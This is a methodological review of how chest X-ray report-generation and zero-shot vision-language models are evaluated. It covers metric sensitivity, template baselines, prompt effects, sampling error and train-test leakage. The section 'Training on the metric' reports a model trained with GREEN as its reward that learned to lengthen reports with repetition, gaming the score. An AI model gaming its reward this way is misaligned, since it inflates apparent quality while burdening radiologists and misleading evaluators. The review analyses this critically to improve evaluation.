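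Rewriting the reference reports changed the ranking of models. On MIMIC-CXR, the report model Libra had a significantly better RadCliQ than CheXOne with the original references. With the 12 rewritten versions, CheXOne was significantly better in six, Libra in two, and four were ties. Word choice was one cause. On another dataset, MedVersa used "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and MedGemma-4B in 0.7%. When the references merged statements about the heart and mediastinum into that word, MedVersa's score rose and MedGemma-4B's fell.

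In one case, a generated report missed an old granuloma (a small scar-like nodule) but described the normal findings correctly. Its GREEN score was 0.833, the result for five matches and one error. When the reference summarised the normal findings in fewer words, GREEN found no matches and the score was 0. Overall, rewriting affected CRIMSON the least of the metrics, and it affected RadGraph F1 about nine times as much.

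Mondal and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the generated reports instead. They used GPT-4 Turbo to reorganise 100 reports by anatomy, and a radiologist judged 92 of the new versions free of errors. BLEU-4 fell from 0.159 to 0.053 and RadGraph F1 from 0.323 to 0.285, while CheXbert F1 barely changed.

### The score of a normal template

A useful control is to submit the same healthy-chest report for every patient. In the worked example, the template "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." has one match and one missed finding, so its GREEN score is 0.50, the same as candidate A's. Its CRIMSON score is 0 because it reports no abnormal findings.

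A CRIMSON score of 0 is meant to represent a normal template, so a positive score should mean that the draft is more useful than the template. This holds for a single abnormal X-ray but not for the average over a test set, because the template scores 1 when the reference is also normal. In a test set with 60% normal patients, the template would average 0.60, so a model averaging 0.50 would be worse than the template despite its positive score.

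As a control, Corbière and colleagues built a template from each dataset's training reports and used RadMatch to compare it with ten chest X-ray models.

| Dataset | Template, significant errors per report | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| IU X-ray | 0.38 | 0.37 |

On MIMIC-CXR, three of the ten models made significantly fewer errors than the template. CheXagent-2 did best, and MAIRA-2 had 2.28 errors. Across the two datasets in the table and CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with reports, models beat the template in only six of 30 comparisons. Most patients in IU X-ray are normal, so a low error count there means little. On MIMIC-CXR, the best models reported only about half of the significant findings.

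An unsupported finding could be a real one that the radiologist left out, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. Comparing a model with the template also shows only whether the model beats a fixed text, not whether its draft saves the radiologist time. Corbière and colleagues recommend a reader study to measure that.

Schwartz and colleagues tried an even simpler control, an empty report. The empty report outscored MAIRA-2's report in 1% to 91% of 150 studies, depending on the metric, although the metrics agreed with radiologists to a similar degree on ReXVal. Validating a metric on complete, well-written reports does not show how it scores a useless one.

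### Training on the metric

A model trained with a metric as its reward may learn to raise the score without writing better reports. Corbière and colleagues describe a project, CheXalign, that used GREEN as the reward. GREEN rewarded reports up to 2.5 times longer, with most of the extra length coming from repetition.

The formula may explain this. A report with one match and one error scores 1/2 = 0.50. If the model repeats the correct statement five times and the judge counts each repetition as a match, the score rises to 5/6 = 0.83, even though the error remains and the radiologist has more text to read. RadMatch counts only errors, so padding does not improve its score, and CRIMSON gives no credit for repeating normal findings.

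A gain on the metric used in training is weak evidence of a better model. A gain on a metric from a different family, or in radiologists' judgments, is more convincing. RadCliQ, for instance, is only partly independent of CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1, because it includes a CheXbert comparison and RadGraph F1.

### The ReXrank leaderboard

*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a public leaderboard that scores report-generation models under the same conditions. The leaderboard uses 10,000 studies from the ReXGradient dataset, along with MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus. It reports eight metrics and has separate rankings for models that write only the findings section and models that also write the impression. In September 2026, the findings-only ranking had 29 models and the other had nine.

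The eight metrics make it easier to spot a model that does well on only one of them, and the four datasets reduce the influence of any single hospital's style. Separate rankings prevent an unfair comparison between shorter and longer reports. But if a reference report omits something or mentions a comparison with an earlier X-ray, that affects every metric that uses the reference.

ReXrank's default metric is RadCliQ-v1. Jeong and colleagues found that its model rankings typically changed more than those of the other clinical metrics they tested when the reference reports were rewritten. They recommend scoring models against several equivalent versions of each reference and reporting how much the rankings vary. Corbière and colleagues, who used ReXrank's test sets for their template comparison, suggest publishing the template's error count for each dataset.

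## Prompts, baselines and sampling error in zero-shot comparisons

Unlike ReXrank's, most zero-shot classification scores come from the papers that introduce the models, and each team designs its own test. *Jolia* (Khlaut, Corbière et al., 2026), a paper on CT scans, notes that zero-shot evaluation "lacks a canonical protocol" and that the exact wording of the prompts can change which model ranks first.

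### Choices that "zero-shot" leaves open

*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXzero, a contrastive model that later papers often use as a baseline. The table compares its protocol with two later ones, from Sourget and colleagues' comparison of six models and from *ProtoCLIP* (Kittler, Bhat and Maier, 2026), which refines CheXzero to detect pneumothorax. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training.

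| Choice | CheXzero's own test | Sourget and colleagues | ProtoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Pneumothorax", "no pneumothorax" | "Chest pneumothorax", "Chest No Findings" | Positive and negative phrases with the finding's name |
| Test images | 500 from CheXpert | 8,950 from MIMIC-CXR | 3,000 from VinDr-CXR |
| Findings in the main score | Five | Six | Pneumothorax |
| Reference | Radiologists reading the images | Labeller run on the reports | Radiologists reading the images |
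| Model version | Average of ten checkpoints | Released weights | Mean of five training runs |
| Threshold | Best on validation labels | None | Set for 95% sensitivity |

The evaluator must also match the dataset's categories to the prompts and decide which ones to keep. *CXR-CLIP* (You, Gu et al., 2023) averaged its VinDr-CXR results over 18 of the dataset's 28 categories. It dropped two vague ones ("other diseases" and "other lesions") and every finding with fewer than ten positive test images. These exclusions make the average steadier but not comparable with an average over all 28.

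Image preparation can matter as much. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers rescored every entry after enlarging or shrinking each test image by 10%, shifting it by 10% and adding noise to about half of the images. The AUC of the best zero-shot entry fell from 0.807 to 0.716.

Evaluators can closely reproduce published scores when they follow each model's original image preparation. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports that eight released models rescored this way all came within 0.0013 of their published means.

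### How CheXzero used validation labels

Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR images and reports, without labels. They did use the radiologists' labels for CheXpert's validation set, in four steps:

1. They compared batch sizes and learning rates by the mean AUC over the five CheXpert findings.
2. After every 1,000 training batches, they calculated this AUC again and saved a checkpoint if it beat the previous best.
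3. They averaged the probabilities from the ten best checkpoints.
4. For each finding, they chose the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four kinds of right and wrong decision in one number.

These steps did not use the 500 test images, so the test score is not contaminated, but the comparison with other models is problematic. The published table lists CheXzero as using 0% of the labels, next to models trained on 1%, 10% or 100% of them. Yet the 200 validation studies, with five findings each, provide 1,000 radiologist labels, which are more reliable than the labeller's output that CheXpert provides for training. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has to query a labelled validation set repeatedly.

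Averaging the checkpoints raised the mean AUC from 0.878 for the best single checkpoint to 0.889, and the mean F1 from 0.563 to 0.606. The radiologists had a mean F1 of 0.619, so the claim that CheXzero performs comparably to radiologists depends partly on steps 3 and 4. A hospital without labelled images could not repeat step 4.

A threshold chosen on one set of images may also suit another set poorly. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in children's X-rays and chose each threshold on validation images. On the official test set of 618 images, the eight pretrained classifiers had sensitivities above 0.96 but specificities below 0.68. The best possible threshold for the test set would have raised balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, by 0.083 on average. CheXzero's thresholds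 were easier to transfer because its validation and test images come from the same hospital.

### CheXzero and CXR-CLIP under other protocols

CheXzero and CXR-CLIP both score higher in their own papers than elsewhere. *Label-Efficient Chest X-ray Diagnosis via Partial CLIP Adaptation* (2025) gives a third set of AUCs, for the 14 findings of ChestX-ray14. (It spells CXR-CLIP as "CXRCCLIP", probably a misprint.) You et al. published six versions of CXR-CLIP, so the table gives ranges for their paper.

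| Source of the AUC | CheXzero, mean | CXR-CLIP, mean | CheXzero, pneumothorax | CXR-CLIP, pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own paper | 0.89 (CheXpert) | 0.78–0.83 (VinDr-CXR) | 0.77 (PadChest) | 0.85–0.91 (SIIM, a pneumothorax competition) |
| Sourget and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| *Label-Efficient Chest X-ray Diagnosis* | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

CheXzero's mean AUC is 0.11 lower in Sourget and colleagues' test than in its own paper. The difference in findings tested explains only about 0.02 of the drop, because the mean on the four findings included in both tests still falls from 0.89 to 0.80. Using a single checkpoint instead of averaging several could explain another 0.01, but Sourget and colleagues do not say whether they averaged.

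Tuning on Stanford labels doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because CheXzero averaged 0.88 on the same four findings in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The prompts, the labeller's errors and the sicker MIMIC-CXR patients are still possible explanations, and the published results cannot separate them. CheXzero trained on all of MIMIC-CXR, so overlap with the training data would have raised the score.

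CXR-CLIP's result is more suspicious. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.45 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.48), so it tended to rank patients with a pneumothorax slightly below the others. A simple classifier on the same image vectors predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which shows that the image encoder was working. The fault is therefore more likely to be in the text vectors or in how the image and text vectors were compared.

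You et al. trained CXR-CLIP on report sections and on sentences that radiologists had written for each label, and "Chest No Findings" resembles neither. But CheXzero and MedCLIP performed adequately with the same prompt. Scoring CXR-CLIP again with "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" would show how much the prompt affects its score. Until someone does this, 0.54 is a poor estimate of what the model can do.

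### Rewording the prompt

In *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?*, Wang, Liu and Arcucci (2024) varied only the prompts. They used GPT-4o to write six styles of prompt for each disease, from the bare name to a paragraph in medical language, and tested three models on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. When the style differed from the one used in pretraining, the AUC fell by 10.17% on average. MedKLIP, which had learned from short descriptions of each disease, lost 18.48% even with the style closest to those descriptions.

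BioViL was the most stable, with changes between +0.16% and −2.5%. Its mean AUC was only 0.588, though, so it had little to lose.

Some of the loss comes from the prompts' content rather than sensitivity to style. The medical-style prompt for atelectasis describes a collapse in the left lower lobe with an obstructed bronchus. Most patients with atelectasis do not match that description, so even a model that matched images to this prompt perfectly would rank many of them low.

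Trying several prompts on the test set and reporting the best one also gives a model an unfair advantage. Suppose six prompts are equally good, but chance makes their AUCs on this test set vary with a standard deviation of 0.015. The best of the six will be about 0.019 above their average. If the baseline is tested only with its published prompt, this selection adds nearly two points to the new model's apparent gain over it.

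Khlaut and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The first is to write many pairs of prompts for each finding and combine them, so that no single wording determines the score. The second is to replace the prompts with averages of real reports, 50 from patients with the finding and 50 from patients without it. Real reports are closer to the text the model trained on, but this method needs 100 labelled reports per finding, so the test is no longer label-free.

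### Weak baselines

A new model can also look better because the older one was badly set up. Tiu et al. report a zero-shot AUC of 0.534, barely above chance, for GLoRIA, an earlier contrastive model, on the CheXpert test set. GLoRIA was trained on CheXpert's own reports, so it should have done well there. You et al. found zero-shot AUCs of 0.78 to 0.84 for it on three other datasets. The prompts or the scoring formula probably did not suit GLoRIA in the first test. In the comparison by Tiu et al., ConVIRT with 1% of the labels scored 0.870 with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 0.725 with a Vision Transformer.

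Copying baseline scores from an earlier paper carries the same risk. The 2025 comparison of 14 findings took its baselines from another group's publication, and its own model scored 0.750 against 0.749 for the best baseline.

In BenchX, Zhou and colleagues retrained older methods under equal conditions and showed how much small adjustments affect scores. For each method, they tried normalising the image vectors before the classifier, initialising the classifier differently, and giving the encoder and classifier separate learning rates. Some earlier papers had used these techniques without emphasising them. With the best settings for each method and all the ChestX-ray14 training labels, the ten models scored between 83.5 and 85.3. Only MGCA and MRM were consistently strong across tasks. These are fine-tuned scores, and a zero-shot ranking of the same models could differ.

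### Gains from medical fine-tuning

For models that answer questions, the natural baseline is the same model before medical training. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two such pairs of small models (4 to 7 billion parameters), Gemma with MedGemma and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. The chest X-ray test had 50 CheXpert images with pneumonia and 50 with no finding. The table shows how many of the 100 each model got right when it had to answer in one word.

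| Question | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is the image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is the image abnormal? | 51 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Is there pneumonia? (with a list of signs) | 41 | 76 | 55 | 50 |
| Is there pneumonia? | 15 | 72 | 64 | 50 |

MedGemma's lead over Gemma ranges from 0 to 57 points, depending on the question. Much of the largest gap comes from Gemma refusing to answer 84 times. Reversing the order of the options raised MedGemma's correct answers from 56 to 75. Its F1 scores imply that it found about 6 of the 50 pneumonias with the original order and 25 with the reversed order, and had no false positives in either case.

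LLaVA-Med had a higher average F1 score than LLaVA over the six questions (0.45 versus 0.35), but it was right on exactly half of the images on each question. Its F1 scores show that it called every image abnormal on four of the questions and none on the other two. Across the study's four imaging tasks, McLaughlin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from medical fine-tuning.

### When the code departs from the protocol

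Even a fully described protocol may not match what the code did. In July 2026, Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, audited a pilot benchmark that was apparently his own. It was meant to compare two prompts for report writing, A and B, on five families of models and 30 MIMIC-CXR studies. The audit found several departures:

- The code for the Claude models had already loaded a default prompt before the script tried to replace it. All 60 calls labelled A or B used this third prompt.
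- Four X-rays were in a format that stores white as the lowest value. The code did not invert them, so the models received negatives.
- The studies were supposed to be frontal views from different patients. One was a lateral view, four had no recorded view, and the 30 studies came from 28 patients.
- Two empty report files had a status of "ok", and a third file was missing.
- The statistical test dropped missing answers separately for each model and prompt, then paired the remaining answers by their position in the list. After the first gap, it was comparing different findings or different patients.

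The scoring rules also affected which prompt looked better. Counting uncertain findings in the generated reports as positive reversed the ranking for one family of models, and leaving out the "No Finding" label reversed it for another.

Kozłowski corrected the statistics but withdrew the performance claims because the code had never run the prompt comparison. One pilot study does not establish how common such errors are. Readers could not have found most of the pilot's errors from the manuscript, and he recommends saving a fingerprint of the exact prompt and image that each model receives.

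### The standard error of an AUC

Even with a sound protocol, a different sample of patients would give a different AUC. The standard error measures how much. For an AUC of A with n₊ positive and n₋ negative images, a common approximation is

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}$$

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that a random positive outranks two random negatives.

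By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.90 on a test set of 500 images, 30 of them positive, has a standard error of 0.038 (Q₁ = 0.818, Q₂ = 0.853), so the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.97. CheXzero's published interval for consolidation on the CheXpert test set is similar, at 0.82 to 0.95.

The number of positive images affects sampling error far more than the total number of images does. The table shows the formula's results for an AUC of 0.90 on real test sets.

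| Test set | Positive images | Negative images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest, rarest findings in the CheXzero test | about 50 | 39,003 | 0.029 |
| VinDr-CXR, pneumothorax | 18 | 2,982 | 0.049 |
| CXR-LT 2026 (NIH images), goitre | 11 | 68 | 0.064 |
| CXR-LT 2026 (PadChest images), enlarged lymph nodes | 10 | 295 | 0.066 |
| CXR-LT 2026 (NIH images), infarction | 3 | 76 | 0.12 |

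Two models tested on the same patients share some of this error, because a set with unusually difficult cases lowers both scores. If r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, then

$$SE_{\text{diff}}^2 = SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1\,SE_2$$

Suppose a new model scores 0.92 on the same 500 images, with a standard error of 0.034. With r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.023. The gain of 0.02 has a 95% interval from −0.025 to +0.065, so it could easily be noise. If 0.8 is instead the correlation between the models' scores for individual images, r is usually a little lower and the interval wider. Detecting a true gain of this size with 80% power would take about 315 positives among 5,250 images.

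Averaging AUC over several findings reduces sampling error. CheXzero's intervals for its five findings imply a standard error of roughly 0.009 for its mean AUC, if errors are independent across findings. Its mean AUC is 0.008 higher than that of the fully fine-tuned ConVIRT and 0.005 higher than that of the fully fine-tuned MoCo-CXR. Neither lead would be significant even if the two models' AUC estimates had a correlation of r = 0.8, because the lead would have to exceed about 0.011.

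### The paired bootstrap over patients

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a formula:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the images of each patient drawn, and calculate both models' AUCs on this sample.
3. Record the difference between the two AUCs.
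4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the gain. Using the same draw for both models is what makes the comparison paired. DeLong's test does a similar job by calculation from the rankings. Vangala and colleagues used it on their eight pretrained classifiers and found that most pairs were indistinguishable on 618 images. (They put the range of AUCs at 0.026, although the means in their own table run from 0.893 to 0.974.)

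Resampling images instead of patients makes the confidence interval too narrow when patients have several images. MIMIC-CXR's official test split has 5,159 images from 293 patients, an average of nearly 18 each. If the errors on two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, a rough correction makes the interval 2.4 times as wide.

For scores that count hits or correct answers, McNemar's test uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If CoNNS's localisation score on MS-CXR is the percentage of the 167 test images it gets right, its lead of 87.2 to 84.4 over the best earlier model is about five images. Even if CoNNS gained those five hits and lost none, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.06.

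The bootstrap becomes unreliable when a finding has very few positives. The zero-shot part of CXR-LT 2026 covers six findings in 384 test images, 305 from PadChest and 79 from the NIH. The winning team's mean average precision was 0.432 (95% interval 0.390 to 0.523). Only three images show an infarction, and about 5% of bootstrap samples of all 384 images contain none of them. Dong and colleagues leave a finding out of the average when a sample has no positives for it. The winner's average precision for infarction was only 0.023, so leaving it out raises the mean to 0.513. This probably helps explain why the interval extends so far upward.

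The winner still has a convincing lead over the runner-up, an entry based on CheXzero that scored 0.311 (0.278 to 0.380). The third team's 0.224 is not far above random scoring, which would reach about 0.17 because scoliosis is present in 71% of the images.

### Repeated runs and multiple comparisons

Retraining a model from a different random start also changes its score. The bootstrap does not measure this variation, while repeated runs do not measure the error from the choice of patients. *ProtoCLIP* reports a pneumothorax AUC of 0.94 on VinDr-CXR (interval 0.937 to 0.944), compared with 0.93 for MedKLIP. The interval reflects only the variation between five training runs. With 18 positive images, the standard error from sampling patients is about 0.039, which gives an interval more than 20 times as wide. The lead over MedKLIP is therefore negligible. The lead over CheXzero, which scored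 0.85, may be real if the two models' errors are strongly correlated.

Kittler and colleagues also compared batch sizes and other settings by their pneumothorax AUC, which ranged from 0.924 to 0.943, and kept the best. They do not describe a separate validation set, so the settings may have been tuned to the 18 test cases.

Variation between runs matters more when there are few training labels. With 1% of the VinDr-CXR labels, the BenchX scores for MedKLIP had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs, compared with 0.1 for ConVIRT, so a single MedKLIP run could be two points too high or too low. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) do not claim significance for AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88 because they had not kept the results of individual runs.

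Testing many differences produces false positives. Kozłowski's audit covered ten combinations of model and prompt, or 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 90%. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the audited data it reduced the number of significant pairs from 27 to 20. The p-values are still too small because the test treats the 14 findings from each study as independent.

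Papers that compare a new model with ten others on six datasets rarely correct for multiple comparisons, and unpublished trial runs add more. During the development phase of CXR-LT 2026, for example, 23 teams submitted 2,475 sets of predictions and received their scores immediately. For the zero-shot task, these scores came from 200 labelled images. The organisers then limited each team to five submissions on the final test set and showed no results until the end.

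## Overlap between training data and test data

Repeatedly scoring a model on a test set leaks information about the test data indirectly. Leakage is more direct when the model trains on the test images, on other X-rays of the same patients, or on reports from the department that supplied the test labels. Chest X-ray research is prone to all three kinds of direct leakage because most groups take their training and test data from the same few public collections.

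### The same image in both sets

The simplest check is a file hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have identical codes, but saving an image in another format changes the code. File hashes therefore can't match the RSNA Pneumonia images to their originals in ChestX-ray14, because Shih and colleagues converted the files to another format and gave each a random new identifier. (They published a list linking the two.)

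A perceptual hash summarises what the image looks like. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, used one to look for images shared between tuberculosis datasets:

1. Convert each X-ray to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Break the small image down into coarse and fine patterns, and keep the coarse ones.
3. Record whether each coarse pattern is stronger or weaker than the median. This gives a code of 64 bits.
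4. Flag two images from different datasets if their codes differ in at most four bits.

A flagged pair of images is only a possible duplicate, since chest X-rays of different patients in the same position look alike. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) used image encoders to compare the test images of SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with 1.85 million figures from published medical papers. One encoder flagged 19.8% of the test images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. They inspected all 20 flagged images and found that 19 matched the same view of a different patient and one was a possible duplicate.

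### The same patient in both sets

Two X-rays of one patient share the patient's anatomy, old scars and implants, and often the disease. Researchers usually split the data by patient so that one patient's X-rays don't appear in both the training and test data, but this is difficult with some datasets. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found duplicate images in PadChest and patients recorded with conflicting sexes, so its patient identifiers may not be fully reliable.

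Other datasets have no patient identifiers. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) works around this by keeping groups of near-identical images on the same side of the split. Two dissimilar images of one patient can still end up on opposite sides, so the study also includes an analysis that excludes the test cases most similar to a training image.

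Patient overlap could be large in the RSNA set, which has 30,000 X-rays from 12,274 patients, one of whom has 75. At least 60% of the images must come from patients with more than one. If the organisers had split the images 90:10 at random, each test image from these patients would have had at least a 90% chance of sharing a patient with the training set, so more than half of the test set would have overlapped. Shih and colleagues chose the test images from those that three radiologists had read, and they do not describe separating the training and test sets by patient.

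### Test sets cut from larger datasets

Three common test sets are subsets of datasets that researchers also use for training.

| Test set | Larger dataset | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia | ChestX-ray14 | 3,000 of the 4,527 images read by three radiologists |
| ChestXDet10 | ChestX-ray14 | 542 of 3,543, chosen at random |
| MS-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 167 in the version that Lian and colleagues used |

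ChestX-Det10 (Liu, Lian and Yu, 2020) contains 3,543 images selected from ChestX-ray14 to cover a wide range of appearances. *The Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities ChestX-Det10 Challenge Results* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that these images were split randomly into 3,001 for training and 542 for testing.

The official split of ChestX-ray14 puts 25,596 of its 112,120 images in the test set. A model trained on the official training set has probably seen many of the ChestXDet10 test images. If those 542 images were spread evenly over ChestX-ray14, about 420 would be in its training set. The true number may be lower because disease is more common in the official test set, which has half of all the pneumothorax images by Pedersen and colleagues' counts.

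A model trained only on MIMIC-CXR has no training overlap with ChestXDet10 or ChestX-ray14. However, these two benchmarks are not independent tests, because their images come from the same hospital. CoNNS leads on both, which is weaker evidence than leads on benchmarks from two different hospitals would be.

Models trained on MIMIC-CXR may have seen the test images in MS-CXR, which come from the same dataset. *GLINT* (2026) describes a model trained without the MS-CXR test images. Lian and colleagues say they follow MIMIC-CXR's official split, and *SentZero* (2026) does the same. That split prevents the overlap only if none of the MS-CXR test images are in its training set. Removing only the test images is also not enough, because MIMIC-CXR has an average of 3.5 studies per patient, so other studies of the same patients can remain in the training data.

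### What widely compared models trained on

Documented overlap means that a published source lists the test set, or the dataset it came from, as training data. It does not prove that the model was trained on the test images.

| Model | Documented training data | Tests affected |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, original | CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, a COVID-19 set and RSNA Pneumonia | All four, and through RSNA also ChestX-ray14 and ChestXDet10 |
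| MedCLIP, retrained for BenchX | MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR, MS-CXR |
| CXR-CLIP, some public versions | Includes CheXpert | CheXpert |
| CheXficient | Includes VinDr-CXR | VinDr-CXR |
| MedSigLIP | Public and private medical data, not fully listed | None documented |

Pedersen and colleagues, who did not develop MedCLIP, list RSNA among the original model's training data, so this needs to be checked against the original training code. If they are right, the overlap affects Sourget and colleagues' tests on ChestX-ray14. Assuming RSNA images are spread evenly over the NIH split, about a quarter of the 25,596 test images could have been in MedCLIP's training data. Fytas and colleagues avoided this problem by using the BenchX version, which is also called MedCLIP but has a different training history.

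Bouaziz and colleagues advise against treating CXR-CLIP's CheXpert score as a held-out result without checking which version of the model produced it. The version they tested had a mean AUC of only 0.58 on the five CheXpert findings, so any overlap did not help much. CheXzero scored 0.56 in the same test, compared with 0.89 in its own paper, which suggests that the test setup lowered both scores.

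The overlap between CheXficient's training data and the test data also has no clear effect on its scores. In Akhtar and colleagues' tuberculosis tests, CheXficient beat MedSigLIP by 4.9 AUC points on VinDr-CXR and by 4.3 points on the Shenzhen dataset, for which they report no documented overlap. It scored slightly lower than MedSigLIP on the two other datasets.

CoNNS may have a less obvious overlap through its image encoder. Lian and colleagues list MIMIC-CXR as the training data, but they built the model on a frozen encoder, Rad-DINO-Maira-2. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that the developers' documentation for RAD-DINO lists MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest as training data. If Rad-DINO-Maira-2 was trained on the same datasets, its training data included images from the source of every test in Lian and colleagues' comparison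 except OpenI.

RAD-DINO learns from images without reports or labels, so it could not have memorised the answers, but it could still have adapted to how images from the hospitals in its training data look. CoNNS's lead on OpenI is therefore the classification result least likely to be affected by overlap.

The same documentation study reports that MedGemma's training data included MIMIC-CXR. Kontogeorgis and colleagues evaluated its reports on X-rays from that dataset, so their radiologists may have accepted a larger share of reports than radiologists at a new hospital would.

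### Reports from the same hospital

A model can benefit from overlap even when it has seen none of the test patients, if its training reports and the test labels come from the same hospital. Image searches will not detect this, so evaluators have to compare the sources of the training and test data. They then have to check whether the model's lead holds with labels derived from the images or at another hospital.

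Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, propose a simple measure for microscope slides that would also work for X-rays:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{test patients who also appear in the training data}}{\text{all test patients}}$$

Overlap can be calculated for hospitals as well as patients. In one benchmark, the training and test sets had no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set also appeared in the training set.

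Fytas and colleagues' Cambridge test set is new to the zero-shot models they compared. It is less independent for the fine-tuned models, because they were trained on about 13,000 other images from the same hospital, with labels taken from the hospital's reports.

Language models that judge reports may also have been trained on MIMIC-CXR text. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues that this would hardly help a model find errors that researchers had inserted into the reports, and adds an OpenI test set as a check. The argument is reasonable, but it would not apply to a model that writes reports for the original MIMIC-CXR images.

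### Clinical text that names the diagnosis

Some models receive the indication or an earlier report along with the X-ray. An indication such as "follow-up of known left pneumothorax" names the finding the model is meant to detect. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have it named in the indication, and no other patients do. A model that flags those 30 and guesses at random for everyone else has an AUC of 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 without using the image.

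An evaluator can identify cases where the input text already names the finding by running a labeller on the text, and can then score those patients separately. A radiologist would also have the indication, so a model that drafts reports can legitimately use it. The score is misleading, though, if the paper presents it as a measure of image reading.

### How much overlap raises a score

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how overlap between training and test images affects a chest X-ray vision-language model's test scores. Such an experiment would involve training the same model with and without the overlapping images, then comparing both versions on the same test.

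Akhtar and colleagues came closest to measuring how overlap affects scores, though they used an ordinary image classifier for tuberculosis. Its AUC was 0.999 on validation images from its training dataset and 0.629 on each of two external datasets. They then removed every image that a perceptual hash had flagged as a possible duplicate and retrained the classifier. The gap between the internal and external scores narrowed but did not close. If shared images had been raising the external scores, removing them should have widened the gap. They caution that nobody confirmed which flagged pairs were duplicates and that the removal also changed the mix of patients.

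Xu and colleagues compared the log-probability that each model gave to the correct answer on 247 SLAKE questions about flagged images and 814 about other images. The difference between the two groups ranged from −0.22 to +0.27 per token (a word or word fragment) across four models, and it was +0.03 for BLIP-2, an older general model with no documented medical training. They found no detectable advantage on the flagged images, as one would expect if nearly all the matches were images of different patients.

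The only positive result is from pathology. Zhang and colleagues ran one published model on a single benchmark and compared its results for patients who were in its training data with those for patients who were not.

| Questions | Patients in training data | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 |
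| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that all four gaps are in the same direction. But the groups overlap, because the third row includes the uterine cancer questions, and the comparison groups are small. A rough 95% interval for the third row's 3.8-point gap runs from −10 to +17 points. A benefit from overlap between training and test data is plausible, but this experiment does not establish its size, and the effect could be different for X-rays than for slides.

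### Retrieval and source signals

A model that has memorised a public dataset should be able to match the dataset's images to their reports. Bouaziz and colleagues tested this matching on data their models had not seen. They trained image-text models on PadChest, then had each model rank 6,800 text entries against an OpenI image. They excluded a model pretrained on OpenI. The table shows how often the correct entry ranked in the top ten for two models with different starting weights.

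| Test set | Entries | Chance | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenI | 6,800 | 0.15% | 0.20%, 0.22% |
| PadChest | 15,000 | 0.07% | 0.24%, 0.26% |

The models found the right entry for about 14 or 15 OpenI images, compared with ten expected by chance. They also did badly on PadChest, the dataset they had trained on, so they may have learned little about exact pairs. The OpenI result is therefore weak evidence that learned matches fail to transfer to a new hospital.

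Bouaziz and colleagues warn that several images can share a report, so an entry counted as wrong may have the right text. The pool has 6,800 entries but OpenI has only 3,955 reports, so even a perfect model would choose the designated entry first at most about 58% of the time. Duplicates alone could hardly explain the observed rates of 0.02% to 0.06%. A more serious problem is that a second table, in the supplement, gives a top-ten rate of 1.3% for the same pool, about nine times chance. The paper does not explain the difference between the tables.

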